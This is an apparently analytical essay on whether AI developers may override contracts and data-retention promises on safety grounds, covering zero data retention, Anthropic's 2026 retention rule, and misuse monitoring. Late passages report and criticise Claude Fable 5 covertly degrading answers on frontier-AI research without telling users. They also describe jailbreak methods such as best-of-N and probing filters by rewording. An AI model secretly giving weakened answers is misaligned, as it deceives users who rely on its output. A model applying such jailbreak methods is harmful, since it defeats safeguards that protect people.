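# Whether an AI developer's safety mission can justify breaking contracts or data-use commitments

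## What AI developers promise, and the ways a promise can fail

Companies that build advanced AI systems sell access to them and make promises about that access in contracts, privacy policies and public statements. A business that sends confidential documents to a model, for example, wants to know whether the developer will keep them, read them or use them to build the next model. A commitment is any promise that a developer invites others to rely on, and a data-use commitment covers what data the developer will store, read, share or train on.

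Some of the same companies also have a safety mission, a stated purpose of reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes itself as an AI safety and research company and says a core part of its mission is to make AI safer for everyone, beyond its own products. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a broader aim. Its *US privacy policy* opens with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone.

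A developer's safety mission can conflict with its promises. Suppose a developer has promised a bank not to store its prompts, the texts and files that the bank's staff and software send to the model. Months later, the developer's security team comes to believe that someone is preparing an attack on the payment system, partly through stolen credentials at the bank, and that it could detect the pattern only by comparing weeks of prompts. If the developer stores the prompts because it judges that safety requires this, it has made an override, a decision to break a commitment on safety grounds. Critics fear that a company convinced it is protecting the world from a dangerous technology will often find reasons to do this, and that its customers can rely on its promises only until it judges the stakes high enough.

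The security team's reasoning has real-world parallels. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is based on the claim that some serious misuse can be detected only across many interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards or coordinates the work across several accounts.

Two moral views are relevant to whether the developer may go ahead. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that some acts, including breaking one's word, can be wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Judging the bank's case by either view requires knowing exactly what the developer promised and how it would depart from that promise.

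### Five kinds of commitment

A bank with bargaining power will usually want a negotiated contract signed by both sides, which the bank can enforce and neither side can change alone. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that the reseller Carahsoft offers to US federal agencies gives an idea of this protection. Each order is covered by the data-processing terms in force on its start date. If Anthropic revises its usage policy, the revision doesn't apply until the next order, unless the agency buys more in the meantime. Changes required by law take effect at once, and almost any other change needs both sides' signatures.

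The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* protects signed order forms in a similar way. They take precedence over the rest of the agreement, and later updates generally do not apply to them. But if OpenAI launches a service or feature after the customer signs, the updated terms for it apply from the customer's first use. Developers release new models every few months, so this exception can apply often.

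Most business customers accept standard commercial terms with a click. The customer can enforce the promises in those terms, but the developer writes them and can change them. The main data-use commitment in Anthropic's standard *Commercial Terms of Service* is that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content includes both what the customer sends and what the model returns. OpenAI promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's wording looks broader, since a company can improve a service with customer data without training on it, for example by having staff read transcripts to find common complaints. But the same clause lists purposes for which OpenAI may use content, including to "prevent abuse."

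Anthropic can update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of updates that it decides, "in its sole judgment", materially affect the customer, and other updates take effect when it posts them. Both companies send disputes to a single arbitrator after informal talks (45 days at Anthropic, 60 at OpenAI), rule out class actions, and generally cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might well cover a deliberate breach. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, but they apply the cap only as far as the law permits and let either side seek an order to stop a breach. For a bank whose prompts are accumulating on someone else's servers, such an order is probably worth more than damages. The bank's depositors, whose account details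 may be in those prompts, have no claim of their own under OpenAI's agreement, which excludes third-party rights.

Individuals who chat with ChatGPT or Claude are covered by consumer terms and a privacy policy, which contain weaker promises. OpenAI's US privacy policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so the bank cannot rely on that policy and a consumer cannot rely on the bank's contract. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to use content to develop and improve its services. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's consumer terms that lets Anthropic train on users' material unless they opt out. Even if they opt out, Anthropic may train on material that its systems flag for safety review. The promise to consumers about training therefore has a safety exception that the sentence about training in the commercial terms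 lacks.

Regulators matter more than lawsuits. According to ConductAtlas's *AI Model Training Data Use*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can investigate companies that mislead consumers about their data. Anthropic tells people in Europe, Britain, Brazil and Australia that they can complain to their data-protection authorities. A developer can change its consumer terms on its own. OpenAI, for example, gives 30 days' notice of material changes and treats continued use as acceptance, according to ConductAtlas's summary.

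A public pledge is a statement made in a blog post, policy document or speech. OpenAI's August 2026 post on data retention, for example, offers what the company calls "a clear promise". The developer can withdraw a pledge by publishing a new one. A pledge also doesn't automatically become part of a contract. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* supersedes earlier communications between the parties, so a bank that read the post before signing would need to find the promise repeated in the documents it signed. A regulator may treat a false public statement as deception, but a pledge is harder to call deceptive if the company meant it at the time and later changed its mind openly.

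The last kind is the corporate charter, the founding document that sets a company's purposes and its directors' duties. Anthropic's US customers contract with "Anthropic, PBC", a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into the charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance, and directors and shareholders together can amend the charter. The bank can do neither. A charter may even work against the bank, because it commits the company to the mission and a director could cite it as a reason to store the prompts.

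### Four things a developer can do with a prompt

The disputes over data-use commitments often run together four activities that a contract can permit or forbid one by one.

A model cannot answer a prompt without temporarily processing it. This usually takes seconds, but caching, which stores intermediate calculations so that repeated prompts cost less, can extend it to hours. OpenAI gives 24 hours as the limit for such caches in its data guide for developers.

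Storage for abuse monitoring means that the provider keeps a copy of data to look for misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps data from its API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) for up to 30 days. It may keep the data longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

A developer can store text without human review, that is, without a person reading it. Anthropic, for instance, has automated systems assess the data it retains on its strongest models by default.

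Training adjusts a model using the text, so what the model learns from it shapes later answers to other people. Training is harder to undo than storage, which a provider can end by deleting a log.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, explains that a provider can keep data for a while without training on it, and that a promise not to train does not commit the provider to deleting anything. OpenAI sells arrangements that also distinguish storing content from letting staff read it. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs but keeps staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers (automated filters) flag as possibly breaking its rules, and staff may read it.

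A developer could therefore store every prompt the bank sends without breaking a promise not to train on them. A confidentiality clause would protect the bank somewhat better. Anthropic treats customer content as confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms, so the agreement would have to give it a right to store the prompts. A bank that wants certainty has to negotiate a promise about storage.

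### Zero data retention

That promise is called zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a page of its technical documentation, puts the cut-off at the moment the model's response is returned to the customer. The customer has to request ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a new account that the bank opens for a subsidiary starts without it.

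The exceptions are wider than the name suggests. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and it may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, which it is legally required to report.

Some features also require storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests processed in the background) for 29 days, the contents of code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. ZDR customers can use these features, but Anthropic treats doing so as opting out of the arrangement for that data, so a single engineer at the bank can give up the protection without the bank's lawyers knowing.

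Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements can also exclude whole models. Anthropic's strongest models have been excluded since June 2026, when the company began requiring 30 days' storage for what it calls covered models. According to Business Standard, customers of Google's cloud service must configure particular features carefully to reach zero retention, and one search feature can involve storing derived queries for up to three days. The newspaper concludes that the industry has no single definition of the term. Two banks that both have ZDR agreements may therefore have been promised quite different things.

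### Five ways of departing from a commitment

If the bank from the earlier example has a ZDR arrangement with the usual exceptions, and the developer now wants the bank's prompts, it has five ways to get them. Only some of them break a promise.

The developer can commit an open breach, meaning that it fails to do what a contract in force requires and tells the bank so. It would say that it is storing the bank's prompts from today, that it knows it agreed not to, and why. This is the plainest form of override. The developer breaks its word and violates the bank's contractual rights, but it does not deceive anyone. The bank can stop sending prompts that afternoon, demand deletion, warn its clients and start a claim. It can also dispute the developer's reasoning, which is useful if the security team has made a mistake.

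In a secret breach, the developer does the same thing without telling the bank. Of the five departures, this one wrongs the bank most. The developer deceives the bank as well as breaking its promise, and the bank goes on sending material it would otherwise have held back. The bank has probably made promises too. OpenAI acknowledges in its August post that for many organisations, a provider's demand to retain data conflicts with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve. If the bank has made such commitments, it unknowingly keeps telling its depositors something false. The developer can argue for secrecy here because a warning might reach whoever holds the stolen credentials. But that argument is available in nearly every security case, and secrecy also spares the developer a claim for damages.

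The developer can instead make a change of terms, in which it announces new conditions for future use without breaching the existing agreement. For example, it could give the bank 30 days' notice that the model will be available only with storage. Prompts from before the change would stay unstored, and the bank could accept, move to another model or leave. Anthropic's own documents contain such a change. The last section of an earlier published version of its service-specific terms covered a programme for customers who volunteer their data. Anthropic's current *Service Specific Terms* add a clause on covered models, which lets Anthropic store and review customers' data for safety and overrides any ZDR promise for those models. These terms also prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict.

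Changing the terms in a way the contract allows breaks no promise, unless the developer had also promised not to make that change. Whether a posted update can override a promise that the bank negotiated and signed separately depends on the wording of what it signed. Even a permitted change can still wrong the bank. If the developer won the bank's business with the ZDR promise while already planning to withdraw it, it misled the bank. Notice is also of little use to a customer that cannot afford to leave. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that ends the contract without cause immediately owes the rest of any minimum spend it committed to, and rebuilding a bank's software around another model also costs money. An attacker who plans to strike next week will be finished before the 30 days' notice is up, so an urgent case puts pressure on the developer to act dishonestly instead of waiting.

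Reinterpreting vague words is quicker. The developer announces no change and admits no breach, but decides that the old promise always allowed what it wants to do. A developer with a clause like OpenAI's could argue that storing prompts to trace an attacker is a use of content to "prevent abuse", which the clause permits. That is the ordinary meaning of the words for most customers, but applying it to ZDR customers would defeat the purpose of ZDR, which is to keep their content out of the logs used to prevent abuse. The developer might also have software summarise each prompt, then store the summary and call it metadata.

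A reinterpretation can be honest, because contracts leave some questions open. A developer that adopts a reasonable reading and tells the bank about it does no wrong, even if an arbitrator later disagrees. A fair test is whether the developer would have been willing to state its reading to the bank's lawyers before they signed. If not, the reinterpretation is a breach, and a secret one if the bank never hears of it. Courts traditionally guard against this by reading ambiguous words against the party that wrote them. Anthropic's standard terms remove that safeguard by providing that neither party counts as the drafter.

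Finally, the commitment may contain a carve-out, an exception written into it before anyone needed one. Anthropic's exception for flagged content would allow the developer to keep the suspicious sessions at the bank if its automated systems flagged them. The bank accepted that exception along with the promise, so the developer breaks no promise, deceives no one and, as long as it uses the exception for its intended purpose, does not wrong the bank. But the developer may still not get the data it wants. A patient attacker whose prompts each look harmless will not trigger the filter, and the exception does not cover the weeks of unflagged traffic that the security team hoped to compare.

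OpenAI has reserved a broader right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer "if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, and the customer then falls under Safety Retention for that model. The August post says that OpenAI staff cannot review ZDR customers' content, and it mentions no exception apart from the images. The two statements are consistent only because a customer moved to Safety Retention no longer has ZDR for that model. The reservation appears in the guide for developers but not in OpenAI's *Service terms*, which take precedence over the main agreement in a conflict, so a lawyer at the bank who read only the *Service terms* and the main agreement could miss it.

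A carve-out justifies the developer only if the bank had a fair chance to know about it and the developer uses it only for its intended purpose. If the developer tuned its filter so that it flagged every prompt the bank sent, it would be storing all of them under an exception meant for a few, and the bank could fairly call that a breach.

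## The 30-day data retention rule for Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and declined to offer zero data retention on either. It would store prompts and responses for 30 days so that its systems could scan them for patterns of misuse. Customers with zero data retention agreements could accept the storage or stay on older models.

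Anthropic had been considering such a change since at least February, when it published a goal on data retention in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates. In that goal, now archived under *Previous goals*, the company argued that giving every customer ZDR would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse and to learn from how people use its systems. It promised to finish an internal report on the subject by 1 April and finished it on 29 March. On 5 May Anthropic announced "a major project" to improve its retention practices for certain future models, on safety grounds. This gave customers who read the announcement five weeks' warning, but without details of the change.

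### What the rule required

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is generally available with extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changes retention only for organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic already stored the data of consumers and other business customers.

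The rule also applies when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. With Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service, the customer has to enable retention, and the stored text stays with Amazon or Google. On Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer with ZDR needs a separate Azure subscription for the covered models. On Anthropic's own platform, the customer has to turn on retention for a particular workspace, a part of the account with its own settings, and its other workspaces keep ZDR. A bank that did nothing in June therefore lost access to the new models, but Anthropic did not start storing its prompts.

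Anthropic deletes stored conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no employee can read them. If the systems flag a conversation, a member of a small approved group may open it, and the software records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

According to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written for corporate security teams, Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything except safety. Safety included catching novel attacks, abuse spread over many requests, and new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). It also included reducing false alarms from Anthropic's filters, which presumably means examining some conversations that turn out to be harmless.

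Anthropic has never explained why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued only that it needed the data "for a meaningful period of time." Forrester noticed that the number matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. That connection seems doubtful, because the order concerns models, not customers' prompts. OpenAI also keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, so industry habit is a simpler explanation.

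### From the June rule to the November release

Many regulated companies could not use the new models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally understood the security argument, but that adding another supplier with access to sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers, updating contracts and meeting internal storage and audit rules. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that even Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, restricted internal use of the models.

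CX Today's other claim, that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, is too broad. The GDPR allows a company to pass personal data to a supplier under a suitable contract, and European banks already do this with their cloud providers. For most of these banks, the obstacle was probably the work and risk of adding another supplier.

In its August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic admitted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention," as Business Standard quotes it. The company added that the policy put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not do the same. Since Anthropic expected to lose sales, this is some evidence against the suspicion that safety was a pretext for collecting valuable data. But it doesn't show that the rule was necessary,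 because a company can sincerely accept a loss for a precaution that does little good.

Competitors did not adopt the same rule. On 19 August, five days after the risk report came out, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. The customer's text is stored either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff still cannot read the text unless the customer chooses to share it when appealing a restriction. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

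The contrast is narrower under OpenAI's current terms. By late November, OpenAI's developer guide listed zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. The guide also allows OpenAI to move a ZDR customer to Private Retention for a given model, on written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text but its staff normally cannot read it. OpenAI attaches no safety condition to this right, though it does attach one to its separate right to move a customer to Safety Retention.

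The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, responded on X that customers' data would be stored in infrastructure the customers own while Anthropic supplied the automated monitoring, The Stack reported. On 1 September the company announced the system as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Competition may have hurried the announcement, but it probably didn't produce the design. According to Help Net Security, eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months working on the question with Anthropic. The company says it consulted more than 100 customers in all. They were mostly large buyers who chose to take part, so smaller firms may have had different needs.

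EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. It released an early version of EFS on 23 November. Business Standard describes how it works. The customer still has to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot open the data behind it.

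Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the customer's security team gets a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses. The team can feed this into its existing monitoring tools. The customer pays for the storage. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

Under the terms in force in late November, the rule covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets data storage for at least 30 days as the default. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement now extends to Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers and mainly for their internal applications. Some products built on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

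A company that doesn't qualify for either arrangement faces much the same rule as in June, so the CX Today headline that Anthropic "drops" its requirement goes too far. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the change more accurately.

### Whether Anthropic broke a contract

Forrester says that the rule "overrides existing zero-retention agreements" and that a company using one of the new models voids its negotiated agreement for that traffic. Anthropic says that customers eligible for zero data retention can keep using earlier models under their existing settings and agreements. The two statements are compatible because existing agreements still protected prompts sent to older models, and Anthropic offered the new models on different conditions.

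Judging by the published terms, this was a change of terms. Anthropic announced the condition when it released the models, so nobody had been using them with zero data retention before, and it stored nothing until the customer enabled retention. Anthropic says on its help page that it may designate a model as covered when the model's capabilities warrant extra safeguards, and that the storage policy then applies wherever that model is offered. Forrester cites no contract that Anthropic broke, and its word "overrides" would mislead readers who take it to mean that Anthropic began storing text it had promised to discard.

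The rule was harsher than Forrester suggests in one respect, because Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace where people can reach a covered model. If an administrator at the bank turns on retention in the main workspace to try Fable 5, the bank also loses ZDR for the older models its staff use there. The bank can avoid this by using a separate workspace for Fable 5, if the administrator knows to open one.

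The negotiated contracts are private, and some could change the conclusion. Suppose a bank's contract promises zero data retention (ZDR) on every model Anthropic offers, now or later, entitles the bank to new models as they come out, and allows changes only by signed amendment. Anthropic would then breach the contract by refusing to supply Fable 5 without storage, though it would do so openly, since it announced the policy. If the contract promises ZDR but doesn't mention access to new models, Anthropic could probably withhold Fable 5 lawfully. The case would be harder if the contract ruled out all storage and an engineer at the bank switched retention on. The bank could argue that an engineer has no power to amend its contract, and Anthropic could answer that it had followed the customer's own instruction.

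For customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the answer may also depend on their contracts with those companies. The rule put other companies' promises at risk too. Forrester warns that any software supplier could switch to one of the new models overnight. A supplier that had promised its clients zero retention and then turned on Fable 5 with storage would have broken that promise, even though Anthropic had broken none.

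Even if Anthropic broke no contract, a bank that signed a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement in April, expecting to build on the next model, might complain that Anthropic already had doubts about offering ZDR on such models. Anthropic had published those doubts in its February roadmap, which partly answers the complaint. It is not publicly known whether its sales staff mentioned them to customers.

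### Why ten requests can show what one cannot

Anthropic's safety argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a subtler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

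A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak signals add up. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and one of them is malicious. A filter marks some requests as suspicious, and each suspicious request is three times likelier to come from the malicious account than from any given innocent one. Before any requests arrive, the odds that a particular account is malicious are 1 to 99,999. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, each suspicious request multiplies those odds by three:

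odds after *n* suspicious requests = (1 / 99,999) × 3ⁿ

After one suspicious request, the odds that a customer is an attacker are 3 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.003%. If the provider suspended accounts on that evidence, it would punish more than 33,000 innocent customers for each attacker it stopped. After five suspicious requests the probability is 0.24%. After ten, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability is about 37%, which is too low to conclude that the customer is an attacker but high enough to justify a closer look. A provider that keeps no record of requests after checking them can't combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 0.003% however many suspicious requests a customer sends.

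The 37% figure overstates how well monitoring works because it assumes that requests are independent, so that one suspicious request from an innocent account makes another no more likely. In practice, suspicious requests cluster. A security tester whom a bank pays to probe its defences may send them all day. If 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to testers whose requests look exactly like an attacker's, then the attacker is one of 101 similar accounts. However many requests the provider compares, the probability that such an account is malicious stays below 1%. The calculation also ignores the requests that looked harmless. Ten suspicious requests are much weaker evidence of an attack when they come from a bank that sends a million requests a month than when they come from an account that sends twelve.

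Anthropic has some evidence from real attacks to support retention. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, says Anthropic gave a second reason for keeping data, which is to catch attackers who take over a customer's account or key and use it against that customer. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. Each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary by itself. The blogger reasonably finds this more persuasive than the argument about weapons and large campaigns, since the customer itself benefits. The security team at the imagined developer in the bank example feared this kind of attack.

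Help Net Security describes another case, from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

These are Anthropic's own accounts, and they don't include the most useful figure, the number of attacks Anthropic would have missed under ZDR. Anthropic also says little in them about why the rule covers only the strongest models. In the misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in the threat report (Anthropic, 2026), the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which the rule covers. This is partly because attackers had limited access to the covered models, since Fable 5 came out only in June and Mythos 5 was never on open sale. Anthropic can also argue that a similar attack with a stronger model would do more damage. But the cases support a rule covering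 all models at least as well as they support the rule Anthropic adopted.

### Whether the provider has to hold the text

The calculation needs only a running score for each account. A provider's software could rate each request, add the rating to the score and discard the text. This would work fairly well against best-of-N jailbreaking, where many attempts each look a little suspicious. It would probably miss a person who asks about a software weakness on Monday and remote access on Thursday, because neither question would score high on its own. To catch that pattern, the software has to compare what the two questions were about, so the provider has to keep the text or a detailed description of it.

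That someone could be the customer. The three arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What it can detect | Who can read the text | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stores the text | Patterns across requests and accounts, including ones that staff first recognise later | The provider's approved reviewers, after a flag | Little until it deletes the text |
| Customer stores the text under its own keys | Patterns in that customer's traffic that automated scans can recognise | The customer's staff, and scanning software | Review by its own staff, and material for improving its filters |
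| Provider stores signals only | Repeated requests that each look somewhat suspicious | Nobody, once processing ends | The means to check an alert or search old traffic |

Provider storage is best for studying new attacks. If Anthropic's staff discover an unfamiliar jailbreak, they can search the previous weeks for other people who tried it, read the flagged conversations and improve the filters. But this also keeps many companies' confidential text in one place. Thieves would want it, and a court might order Anthropic to hand some of it over.

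When customers store the conversations themselves under EFS, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review them, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers, Help Net Security reports. This makes it harder for Anthropic to pursue two of the aims it announced in June, understanding new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms. Anthropic could presumably still update the scanning software and run it over the previous 30 days of conversations, which could catch attacks that nobody recognised at first. But to work out what a new attack looks like, its researchers would have to rely on other traffic or on conversations that customers agree to share.

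Comparing activity across customers is also harder. An attacker who uses keys stolen from five companies leaves only a fifth of the pattern in each company's storage. Anthropic could compare the alerts, but only if a fifth of the pattern is suspicious enough to trigger one.

Another weakness is that alerts sent to the bank are useful if a thief has stolen one employee's key, but much less useful if the "customer" is a front company that criminals set up, or if the thief also controls the bank's cloud account and can delete the logs. Anthropic now receives an alert as well, so it can at least investigate or suspend the account, though it must do so without reading what the account sent.

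For most of the customers who objected to the rule, these losses look tolerable. A large bank is unlikely to be a front company, and its security staff know better than Anthropic's which of its employees should be testing for vulnerabilities. Anthropic evidently came to a similar view. In June it required that ZDR customers who wanted the new models have their text kept for 30 days, and that Anthropic or its cloud partner do the keeping. The first requirement has decent support. Within three months Anthropic had agreed to drop the second for eligible customers, so it can hardly have been essential to safety in their case.

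The temporary ZDR arrangement is harder to reconcile with the June argument. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable models without anyone having to store their text yet, even though theft of enterprise credentials was among Anthropic's main reasons for the rule. Perhaps the extra risk from well-known companies is small over a few months, especially as the filters still check each request and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Or perhaps Anthropic was losing business and accepted a risk it would rather have avoided. Either way, 30-day storage was less necessary for these customers than it seemed in June, when Anthropic made it a condition of access.

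## Limiting or withdrawing a service on safety grounds

A developer can also act on its safety judgement by making a model less useful or by withdrawing it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit that users could not see, and on 12 June it withdrew the model from every customer after an order from the US government. The company was already in court with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over two limits on military use that Anthropic had refused to drop. The three cases differ in who made the decision and whether the customer knew about it.

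### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had extra safeguards on several subjects. Anthropic's software passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic put a hidden limit on requests about building frontier language models, the most capable kind. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse and didn't tell the user when it did so.

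Anthropic disclosed the practice in its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document published on launch day. It has since rewritten the passage, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quotes the original in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his newsletter Interconnects. The limit covered requests for help with pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic named three methods it could use: altering the user's prompt before the model processed it, applying steering vectors (which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it writes), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts only a small part of the model).

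*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply that the limit fell heavily on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening roughly 30% or more of their answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI laboratories probably send far more traffic than average, so the real share was probably lower.

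Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. It argued that enforcing this ban in software would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

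On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." It kept the restriction but made it visible. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. A flagged API request returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to take over.

Under the original policy, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that some answers would be worse, but it did not tell the people who received those answers. Some press coverage misreported this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic had not disclosed the limit in the model's documentation.

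### Restricting a request and hiding the restriction

Some of the people who objected to the secrecy accepted the restriction. Mowshowitz calls the concealment a serious mistake, but thinks Anthropic has fully legitimate reasons not to want other companies to build frontier models with Fable, even if some are competitive. Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its power to impose its visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, frustrating as they were, and asked why it had not treated requests about AI research the same way. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

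Anthropic's terms only partly support the restriction. A customer that uses Claude to build a competing model breaks a rule it accepted, and Anthropic can refuse to help. But the filter selects requests by subject, so it could also catch a university group that studies how pretraining works and may never build a competing model. For such users, Anthropic has to rely on a supplier's general freedom to decide what its product will do. That is a good enough reason to refuse a request, provided the customer knows about the refusal.

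Hiding the restriction caused a different kind of harm. Suppose a researcher in that group asks Fable 5 why her training run keeps failing, and the weakened model gives a plausible answer that leaves out the real cause. She can't tell this answer from the model's best attempt. She may spend a week on the wrong fix, or decide that her method doesn't work and publish that conclusion. She also pays the full price for Fable, twice that of Opus. If Anthropic had refused openly, she could have asked a colleague or used another model.

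The harm also reached researchers whose answers Anthropic had not weakened, because they could not tell whether it had. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for work in his own field. The 0.03% estimate covers only the answers Anthropic expected to weaken, not the others that users now had reason to doubt.

In an explanation Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, which let Anthropic ship the model quickly.

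The argument for secrecy has some merit, since banks don't tell fraudsters which detail of a payment set off the alarm. But a bank that suspects fraud blocks the payment rather than sending half the money and reporting that it sent all of it. The secrecy was also likely to work worst against its intended targets, because a rival laboratory can run the same task on several models and notice that one does unusually badly, while a researcher working alone may not. Anthropic also had an honest alternative, which it began to introduce within days, although it produced more false alarms. One benefit to Anthropic of hiding the limit was that it avoided delaying its own launch.

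The hidden limit falls between a carve-out and a secret breach. Anthropic published the exception before anyone used the model, which counts in its favour. But it did so in a safety document that few customers read, and it designed the limit so that nobody could know when it applied. Whether Anthropic broke a contract depends on what each customer's contract promised about the quality of the service. The case that it misled people is stronger, since they asked Fable 5 for help and reasonably took its answers for real attempts.

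Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it was keeping the restriction because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. However, the company's revised system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", which will not have reassured anyone who suspected a commercial motive.

### The Department of War's demand for all lawful uses

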